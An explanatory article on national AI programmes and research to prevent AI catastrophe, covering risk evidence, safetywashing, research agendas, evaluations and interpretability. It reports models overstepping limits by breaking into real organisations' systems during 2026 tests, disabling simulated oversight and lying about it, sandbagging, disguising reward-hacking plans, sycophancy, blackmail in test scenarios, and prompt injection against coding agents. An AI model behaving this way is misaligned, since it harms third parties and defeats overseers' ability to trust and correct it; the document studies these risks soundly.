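# Research to prevent AI from threatening humanity in national AI programmes

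## What is a national AI programme, and how could AI threaten humanity?

A national AI programme is a government's plan for artificial intelligence (AI), with its own goals, budget and responsible bodies. Most are meant to make a country richer, more secure or less dependent on foreign technology. They pay for computers, train specialists, fund university research and introduce AI in hospitals and ministries. Some governments also fund research to keep very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They differ on how much to fund, who should do the research, and whether it belongs in the same programme as efforts to build stronger AI.

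### The parts of a programme

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a useful example because it has all the usual parts of a national AI programme. It aimed to have more AI discoveries made and sold in Britain, to get as much economic growth from AI as possible, and to set rules that the public would trust and businesses would like. The Office for AI, a team inside government, led the work, and a council of outside experts advised it. Funding was spread across many schemes, as is usual, and ministers put the total since 2014 at more than £2.3 billion of public money.

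The list gives examples of the other parts. For infrastructure, the government put £172 million into a centre for digital innovation and high-performance computing, and promised a review of the country's need for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. For skills, it gave 16 doctoral training centres up to £100 million, enough for 1,000 new PhDs over five years. For research, it provided £46 million for fellowships and promised a new national programme to coordinate the public funders. In the public sector, the health service alone got £250 million for an AI laboratory. The largest sums on the list went to companies and applications, which received far more than research.

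National AI programmes date from about 2016. In October of that year the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. Canada and China issued plans in 2017. Britain published an industrial strategy in 2017, agreed a deal with the AI sector worth nearly £1 billion in 2018, and published its full AI strategy in 2021. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

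Long-term danger appears in both the American and the British documents, a long way from the front page. The American planners looked ahead to systems capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning software that rewrites itself without human programmers. They asked for research on keeping such systems to their designers' original goals, and on confining them while people test them. The British strategy has a short passage headed "The longer term", on artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that could match people across nearly all mental work. Ministers wrote there that worry about such systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Later in the document they promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.)

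The UK Government's response to this in 2021 was modest. It said its first concern was the systems that already existed. It made the Office for AI responsible for coordinating an assessment of long-term risk, and the last of its ten actions on governance was to work out with defence and security experts how to prevent catastrophes. Its only statement about research in the passage was that a general emphasis on AI theory "will support safety".

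### Biological and cyber attack

A catastrophic risk usually means a chance of very large, widespread harm that is hard to reverse. An existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Governments now have considerably more evidence on both, much of it gathered in two international surveys. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts under a mandate that goes back to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and covered work published before December 2025. The UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts reported in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the first survey and co-chairs the second, and the second repeatedly cites the first, so their agreement should count for a bit less than it would if they were independent.

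The worry about biology is that a model could help someone with bad intentions and little training do work that used to take years in a laboratory to learn. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the experts in one study at troubleshooting virology protocols. That is good evidence that models can give expert advice, but making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and hands-on work. Trials conflict on whether AI helps people with these practical steps. The early trials that Bengio and colleagues reviewed found little or no benefit to people using AI, but the samples were small and the models were soon out of date. A newer trial found that systems without safeguards helped people substantially, compared with the internet alone, on tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a weapon.

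Weapons treaties and security laws prevent researchers from directly testing whether AI can help a novice build a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. The United Nations panel listed the size of this risk among the things science does not understand. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon.

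The cyber evidence is firmer, because researchers can check whether a software flaw exists. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of advanced AI models, it fixed 423. The United Nations panel also cited other flaws found that spring, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker with the same models could have found the same flaws.

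So the capability is beyond reasonable doubt. It is less clear who gains from it, since the Firefox count is of bugs that were fixed. Bengio and colleagues found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations, but could not tell how much of the rise in attacks was due to AI, because better detection also raises the numbers. The number of bugs found in a browser is also a poor guide to the odds of a cyber catastrophe, which would have to be far bigger than a breach, such as power or water failing across a country faster than engineers could restore it.

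### Loss of control, and the incidents of 2026

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have some tendency to do so, and someone must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity.

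In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents and found three, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models were playing "capture the flag", a standard exercise in which the player breaks into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The network should have been isolated, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models got into the systems of three real organisations using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the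 three told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic then found a fourth case of its own, from January. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent to go through the transcripts, had missed a batch.

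These incidents are very strong evidence that capable models will overstep the limits people set for them, since they involved real victims, several models, two companies and a government laboratory. Anthropic judged the behaviour in its four cases to be misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued with the task. The incidents are much weaker evidence that humans could lose the ability to stop an AI system. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and told the models to break into something, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The failure was in confining the models during testing, one of the subjects the American planners had wanted research on ten years earlier.

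In laboratory studies, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to trust a test that finds no dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not bring about a loss of control, mainly because they could not carry out long plans unaided. That conclusion is quickly becoming outdated, as the United Nations panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

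### Critical systems and concentrated power

A catastrophe could also start without a terrorist or a scheming AI. Electricity grids, payment networks and hospitals might come to depend on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents might make mistakes, many copies of one model might make the same mistake at once, or an outsider might hijack them. According to the United Nations panel, attackers who hid instructions in material that coding agents read, such as software documentation, got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

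The "up to" figure is the worst result, and it comes from a coding assistant rather than a critical system such as a power station. It is good evidence that a component is weak, but only suggestive about the systems people may build from it. A third survey, by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, prepared for the World Internet Conference, lists critical-system risks among those that have already caused considerable real harm. It treats catastrophic and existential risks as a separate class whose triggers remain poorly understood.

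Finally, people could use AI to seize a country or oppress it. Doing so has so far required soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check and give power to whoever controlled it. The evidence here concerns who owns AI. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, and private firms produced 91% of notable models, according to figures collected by the United Nations panel. Those figures are fairly solid, but the claim that such concentration would lead to tyranny is an argument about the future. The panel said only that it "could enable authoritarian capture".

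In a more covert version, an insider tampers with a model during development so that it secretly serves them. Researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models, but Bengio and colleagues noted that nobody has established whether such tampering would work in practice. The public computing centres in national programmes spread AI power among more countries, but they also give each government more of it.

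### How likely is any of this?

Experts disagree widely, and Bengio is among the worried. In a statement with the panel's report (United Nations, 2026), he said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, went further and called the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" too high. Bengio's claim is more careful because it concerns only the lack of a guarantee and does not quantify the danger.

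Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the sceptical view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero, and would rather governments focused on making society resilient. Both also worked on the International AI Safety Report, whose contributors disagree about this risk.

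People disagree mostly about loss of control, and specifically about its three conditions: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Sceptics expect either that the necessary abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time. The 2026 incidents have not settled the disagreement. They can be read as the result of a misconfigured network and some weak passwords, which competent engineers know how to fix, or as cases of models carrying on despite having evidence that the targets were real. *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (PBS News, 2026) reported that warnings from inside the AI industry revived the debate in September. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning about loss of control.

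Governments have to decide how to respond to AI risks before experts agree about them. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may get it too late. The right kind of research is one of the few responses that reduce both risks.

### Capability research and safety research

Capability research enables AI systems to do more, or to work faster or more cheaply. A recent example is inference-time scaling, in which a model uses extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before answering a question. Developers found that this improves performance, especially on hard problems in mathematics, software and science.

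Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, large or small. One branch is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some researchers record a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it runs, and train a much simpler program to predict from them whether the model is being honest. If such a program proved reliable, it might catch a model that was deceiving its testers.

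Work on making models more capable overlaps with safety research. The written-out reasoning steps that made models better at mathematics also gave safety researchers a record to study, in which o3 sometimes wrote that it might be taking a test. It is still unclear whether these steps faithfully reflect what the model is doing, which is one reason to want tools that examine its activations directly. Those tools require access to the model's internals, and the United Nations panel pointed out that outsiders can check a closed commercial model this way only if trusted evaluators get deeper access than they have now. A government can therefore fund the research in full and still need a company's permission to try it on the models that matter most.

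## What makes research count as preventing a catastrophe?

"Safety research" covers work ranging from keeping a chatbot polite to keeping a model from breaking out of its test network. Only some of it is prevention research, meaning work whose success would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe. A government that wants to fund prevention has to identify that work, and applicants have good reasons to present other work as prevention. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) blamed mislabelled research partly on scientists presenting their work as safety research to grantmakers, and also on corporate public relations and a habit of treating whatever a famous safety researcher publishes as safety work.

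The nearest thing to a ready-made test is a 15-item questionnaire in Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Researchers fill it in about their own papers. They list the hazards the work addresses, describe a future in which it prevents a sudden, large loss of life, and admit how it might speed up AI. The questionnaire does not cover whether taxpayers should pay. A funder could work with four conditions:

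1. The proposal names a route to catastrophe.
2. If the research succeeded, that route would become less likely.
3. The research would not happen soon enough without public money.
4. Its capability spillover, the extent to which it also makes AI more capable, does not cancel the gain.

A proposal has to meet all of these criteria. One that doesn't may still deserve funding, but from a budget for health, industry or civil rights.

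### Naming a route and making it less likely

A reviewer can dispute each step of a proposal to catch models that hide their hacking ability when they recognise a test, but nobody can check a promise to "make AI trustworthy". However, disaster may come by a route nobody has written down, and insisting that applicants name one could exclude general work from funding, such as anomaly detection, which flags behaviour unlike anything seen before. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave room for such work by letting researchers claim diffuse effects, such as better monitoring or incident reporting. That seems a fair compromise if the applicant also says which dangers the monitoring would catch.

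Applicants can link almost any project to preventing a catastrophe if they make enough assumptions, so a reviewer should trust a proposal less with each assumption it needs.

The condition about lowering the odds is needed because research can succeed and still change nothing. Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on deliberately distorted pictures. It also costs more and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, and in 2022 most classifiers in real use were not trained this way. Sandberg gives a more serious example in *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons, but the military resented them for years and may have set the codes to all zeros. An applicant should therefore say who would use the result and what they would have to give up to use it.

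Nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened, so funders fall back on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found recurring gaps between the behaviour a benchmark measures and the risk its makers claim to address. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a worse case in R-Judge, a benchmark on which models read records of AI agents at work and label them safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure, ahead of five of the 21 real models. A funder therefore needs not just a promised rise in a safety score but an argument for why the score bears on the danger, and will have to settle for a rough judgement of size.

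### Why public money?

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called reducing existential risk a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so companies and countries each have reason to spend too little. Timing also matters because a safeguard is of little use if it arrives after the models it was meant for.

However, companies have commercial reasons to do a lot of safety work. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, and *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) treats much of alignment as safety that the market supplies by itself. If so, public money would pay for work that companies were going to do anyway. A funder cannot observe what would have happened without its grant, but it can ask whether a customer would pay for the result.

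Governments can also use the public-good argument as an excuse to let others pay. However, Sandberg points out that one willing funder is enough to produce a protective technology, just as one reckless developer among many is enough to release a harmful one. This is true of published knowledge, such as a method for detecting deception, but not of securing a country's own power grid, which no foreign government will do for it.

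### Spillover and the order of inventions

The spillover condition is based on differential technological development, which Bostrom set out in the same 2002 paper. He thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because bans are hard to enforce fully. But he argued that governments can influence the order in which technologies arrive, and should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear before new pathogens. He counted work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a responsible country does it.

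Later versions focus on relative timing. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission energy as its example. Sandberg, a co-author, adds that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so persistent early support can be worthwhile. He sorts protective inventions into safety technologies, which modify the dangerous thing; defensive technologies, which guard against it; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk.

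For AI, what matters is the gap between when a danger arrives and when the safeguard does. If a project brings a safeguard forward by six months but, through spillover, also brings the dangerous models forward by one, the safeguard gains five months on the danger. If the spillover were eight months, the project would make things worse, however good its safety results. No such figures are available for real projects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a form of the same idea in how a company divides its computing power, and also notes that legitimate safety work can advance capability.

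The approach is weakest where it relies on predicting how research will be used. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg concludes that the approach works best for inventions with direct effects and worst for general-purpose technologies, and AI is one of the most general-purpose technologies.

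Bostrom himself used the principle to argue for getting superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. So a government cannot tell from the principle alone whether to count AI as a danger or a protection. That depends on how large AI's own risk is compared with the risks it might reduce.

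Nielsen's objection is probably the most uncomfortable. If alignment makes models easier to sell, then alignment research speeds up the whole industry, including its progress towards catastrophic capabilities. This effect works through sales and investment, and no benchmark would measure it. The reply is that companies will build the models regardless, so it is better if the models are under control. Who is right depends on how much poor control deters buyers.

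### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tried to measure spillover rather than argue about it. They used the term "safetywashing" for passing off capability gains as safety progress. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

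Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model always ranks as safer, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the more capable model always ranks as less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low.

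| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resists prompts written to get past its refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
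| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, though the result could depend on the formula used for scoring. Calibration, for example, means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It barely correlated with accuracy on a broad knowledge test (0.20) when measured by the error in confidence alone. With the Brier score, a popular alternative, the correlation was 0.96, because that score also rewards a model for being right more often.

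These correlations show that stronger models do better on TruthfulQA, but not that a project to raise TruthfulQA scores would make models stronger, which is what spillover means. A high correlation is better evidence that the project doesn't need public money, since scores will probably improve with the next model anyway. Ren and colleagues themselves said that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

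Hendrycks and Mazeika had already recommended a more direct check for spillover, which is to apply the technique and then measure its effect on both safety and general capability. The 2024 study, which Hendrycks co-wrote, warns that researchers tend to ignore such norms. A funder can make the check a condition of the grant.

Later work supports the study's warning more than its figures. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model a neutral question several times to establish what it believes, then pressuring it to say something else. Among the 27 models tested, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

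Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated with success at customer-service tasks (0.60) but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals (0.08). More knowledgeable models were also more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour). When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the correlation with safe behaviour weakened to −0.16 and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to 0.34, though chance could explain both changes. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. A correlation from a couple of dozen models is tentative evidence about those models and should not decide a national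 budget.

### Hard cases

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. At first this had a reasonable claim to count as prevention, since a model that misunderstands its instructions could do great harm. But users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences tends to produce smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika warned. Companies also do this training without any subsidy. General work on human feedback therefore fails both the public money test and the spillover test. A narrower project, such as one on how models learn to mislead the people rating them, could pass.

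Interpretability research has a clear route to preventing catastrophe, because a tool that reliably exposed deception would make loss of control less likely. It is unclear how much the research spills over into making AI more capable. Knowing how a model works may help engineers build a better one, and Ren and colleagues did not test the field because it had no well-established benchmarks. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave interpretability their highest rating for importance but their lowest for both neglect and ease of progress. A funder would do best to favour work aimed at detecting deception over work aimed at understanding models in general, while accepting that this choice could turn out to be wrong.

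Most research on detecting deepfakes, which are faked images, audio or video, is not tied to any stated catastrophe. Fraud and fake pornography ruin lives, which is reason enough for a justice ministry to fund this research. A forged order or video could plausibly lead to catastrophe during a nuclear crisis, but a project to prevent that would look more like secure military communication than a social media filter. Detectors can also help forgers, who can use them to test and improve their fakes.

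Cyber defence research has a clear route to preventing a catastrophe, but it can help attackers as well as defenders. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to limit it to plainly defensive tools, such as intrusion detectors, and exclude software that attacks a system to find its weak points. That rule would exclude a lot of useful work, such as the Firefox repairs of April 2026, each of which began with finding a flaw. Whether a tool is plainly defensive matters less than whether defenders get the results first and can act on them. Mozilla was able to do so with commercial models, but water companies and volunteer-run software projects often cannot, and public money would make the most difference there.

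Fairness research is almost the opposite case. On the three main bias benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined, the correlation with capability was low, between −0.37 and 0.33, so progress does not automatically come with stronger models, and markets often neglect the people affected. Biased loan decisions are an injustice, and a government should fund work on them for that reason, but they are not a route to catastrophe in the sense used here. Labelling this work as catastrophe prevention would make both the fairness budget and the prevention budget harder to judge.

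A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The strong negative figures for weapons knowledge suggest that this danger grows with general ability, so testers have to repeat the work with every new generation. Companies run such tests themselves, and public money adds a tester with no product to sell. A test improves safety only if somebody delays a release or adds a safeguard because of it, so the proposal should name the decision the test would inform. It should also cover how the model will be contained, because models broke into real organisations during evaluations in 2026.

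A state that builds its own "safe" national model is the hardest case politically. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should run such a project, but warns that an incautious one could damage national security more than the status quo. The report's safeguards include rules for an emergency halt and a board of technical experts with legal power to block training of a new model.

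Even with those in place, building a frontier model is capability research. It could count as prevention if the model replaced more dangerous ones, which would make it a substitute in Sandberg's sense. A national model that only adds another competitor does not replace the others, and it gives the state more power over its citizens. A modest model whose internals outside researchers could study is a better candidate, though it may be too weak to show the behaviour they are worried about.

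People who apply the four conditions honestly can still rank the same two proposals in opposite orders, because they disagree about which danger matters most. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will rate alignment highly, while someone more worried about misuse will point out that a perfectly obedient model would also obey a terrorist.

### Is ordinary engineering enough?

A rival view is that governments should fund reliability and security instead of most of this research. Engineers know how to isolate a network, limit what each program may do, keep backups and learn from near misses. The work is useful whether or not advanced AI ever becomes dangerous, and engineers can judge from real failures whether it is succeeding. The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 strengthen the case for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow heavily from the same tradition, including its preference for several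 layers of defence.

Bostrom argued that trial and error is futile against existential risks. Aviation became safe partly because the industry survived each crash and investigators could study it, but no one would be left to study human extinction. Waiting is harmful even when the possible disaster is smaller. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

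Reliability also differs from safety. A model that carries out every task flawlessly is more dangerous when used by someone planning an attack, and the honesty results show that a model can become more accurate without becoming more truthful under pressure. Much reliability work also does not need public money, because customers already pay for products that work.

Still, the rival view is right about a lot. Isolating test networks and protecting models from theft meet all four conditions about as well as anything in alignment does, and there is far less doubt about whether the methods work. A national programme has good reason to fund this work first and to leave the reliability of commercial products to the companies that sell them.

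## What would the research agenda contain?

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research. They came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several government AI safety institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out their conclusions. It is a good place to start because researchers from both the United States and China put their names to it.

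A committee of eight, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote a draft beforehand, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on existing agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute and the American standards agency. Participants then commented over several rounds, and the committee kept the points on which researchers broadly agreed. Participants took part as individuals, so the document doesn't commit any company or government. A list made this way is good evidence that the problems on it are real, but a poor guide to which matter most, because the easiest way to get 100 experts to sign is to include everyone's subject.

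### Assess, build, control

The Consensus divides the field by stages in the life of an AI system. In risk assessment, researchers estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a developer can decide whether to build or release the system. Development means writing down how the system should behave, building it, and checking that it behaves that way. Control means monitoring the system once it is running and stepping in when something goes wrong. The idea is defence in depth, where each layer may catch what the one before it missed.

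A second meeting followed in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing the rest of society for the failures that prevention misses. The 2025 edition had treated this as a small part of control. It became a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. The 2026 group also thought that existing methods could probably have prevented some of the recent incidents if developers had applied them properly, a problem that more research does not fix.

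Both editions leave out policy research and concentrate on general-purpose AI rather than specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Song and colleagues stressed that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. The Consensus also covers much more than prevention research. The 2026 edition includes priorities on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves. Those are serious harms, but most of that work would fail the four-part test for prevention funding, so a government that adopted the whole list as its prevention agenda would spend much of its prevention budget on other problems.

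### An agenda for avoiding extinction

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much more pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on alignment for years before turning mainly to policy. They think AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, and that solving alignment may take decades. Most of the roughly 400 questions in their agenda are therefore about how to stop AI development.

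They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could later use it for a "Halt", a moratorium that might last decades. The research questions are fairly practical. How much computing power will the most capable models need? How can inspectors tell that a known data centre is not secretly training such a model? What should a government do in the first days of an AI emergency?

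Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. In a US national project, Washington races to build superintelligence and uses it to dominate everyone else's AI. Under a light touch, companies carry on much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, great powers hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. They rated how much of each danger remains:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
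|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project does badly because so many things have to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep its models from being stolen, avoid a war with a frightened rival, align a superintelligence in a hurry, and then not abuse the power it had won. That is a strong argument against the project, but the ratings are only the judgement of two people, who rate the Halt as if it had already been achieved. They admit that it would be hard to achieve, and that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends. A fair comparison would also count what happens if countries try for a Halt and fail.

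The two agendas differ mainly because they rest on different estimates of how long it will take to make alignment work. If researchers can do it within a few years, the Singapore list contains most of what is needed. If it takes decades, nearly everything on that list will arrive too late, and the useful research is whatever gives researchers more time. Nobody knows which is true, but a government can start spending before the question is settled, because both lists include hardware for checking international agreements and better forecasts of AI capabilities.

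### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe and which steps they would find hardest. Testers turn those steps into tasks, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a practice network. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a refusal doesn't show whether it could do the task. They may give it software tools, use a version without the trained refusals, or retrain it slightly. Finally, they compare the result with a threshold above which the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. Trials that compare people with and without AI help, like those on biological tasks, are called uplift studies.

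Most of this work addresses misuse. Researchers have also started to test models for abilities that could contribute to loss of control, such as copying themselves to another machine, resisting shutdown, or improving the software that runs them. Bengio and colleagues regard the results as early evidence about separate abilities.

Testers are very good at finding failures. In one competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use, though the count doesn't measure how dangerous each exploit was. A test that finds no failures proves much less, because testers can try only a finite number of prompts and users will combine models with tools in ways that nobody tried. The true worst case is therefore at least as bad as the worst behaviour found in testing. In April 2025 OpenAI's own tests missed that a new version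 of its GPT-4o model flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

This problem is worse when models can detect that they are being tested. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's output included so many remarks that it was probably in a test that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Detection matters most in tests of how a model tends to behave, because the model can pass by behaving well only during the test. Hiding an ability is harder because the model has to do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging, without making it obvious.

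Bengio and colleagues suggest removing clues that distinguish a test from real use, watching for suspicious behaviour during the test, and giving outside testers deeper access to the model. Companies are reluctant to hand over their models, which are their most valuable property. Researchers have therefore designed set-ups that prevent the tester from copying the model and the company from seeing which tests are run, so neither side has to trust the other much. Engineers know roughly how to build these set-ups, but few companies have put one into use, and it is still unclear how much access each kind of test needs.

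### Training models to behave

In alignment training, a developer first writes down how the model should behave. Several companies publish these documents, under names such as "constitution" or "model spec". The developer then trains the model towards that behaviour using feedback from people or other AI models. Developers also use adversarial training, with hostile prompts instead of the distorted pictures used for image classifiers. If all of this worked, it would reduce the danger of loss of control, and the model's refusals of harmful requests would make misuse harder.

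However, the training rewards a good score. Song and colleagues describe a model that wrote "let's hack" while working on programming tasks, then found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it kept making them and learned to disguise them. This is only one experiment, but it is worrying because a developer who looked only at the model's written reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded.

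The most impressive measured result concerns a model's knowledge and has little to do with its goals. In a 2025 experiment described in the 2026 Consensus, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, then tried to teach it the dangerous knowledge. The model was more than ten times as resistant as models given the usual treatments after training. By comparison, the best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" something withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining.

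Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data is particularly useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their users can switch off an outside filter or train away a refusal, but they can't easily restore knowledge the model never had. This method helps much less against loss of control, because a useful model needs to know a lot about software, and the same knowledge would help it evade its operators. Nobody yet knows which other abilities developers can filter out this way, and the experiments are slow and expensive.

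Scientists do not know whether today's models have coherent goals at all. In practice, alignment researchers work on models' behaviour and hope that this also shapes any goals the models have. Behaviour also gets harder to judge as models become more capable than the people rating them. Research on "scalable oversight" tries to address this by having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, or by giving a weaker model extra computing power to check a stronger one. This might work, but the AI doing the checking also needs to be checked. Bengio and colleagues warn that such methods could help developers build systems that humans can no longer monitor, which would be a particularly bad spillover. Other researchers assume that training may fail, and look for ways to monitor and contain models that nobody can trust.

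### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research might help to tell whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. Once researchers have found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies dishonesty, they alter it. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the pattern probably helps cause that behaviour, and researchers can use it as an alarm in new situations. This might catch a model that behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

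Developers think the methods are good enough to use. By 2026 some were including interpretability in their alignment assessments and others were monitoring models' internals while they ran, but this doesn't show that the methods work. Bengio and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the newer techniques beat much simpler ones, including methods that never look inside the model. A public funder could help settle this by having a hidden deception trained into a model and testing whether a team with interpretability tools finds it faster than a team without them. Until teams with the tools have convincingly won a few of these contests, interpretability is promising but unproven, and no government should rely on it to approve a dangerous model.

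### ARIA and the search for proof

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than any test can offer. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, has a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees about AI systems (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme's first director, Dalrymple, laid out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

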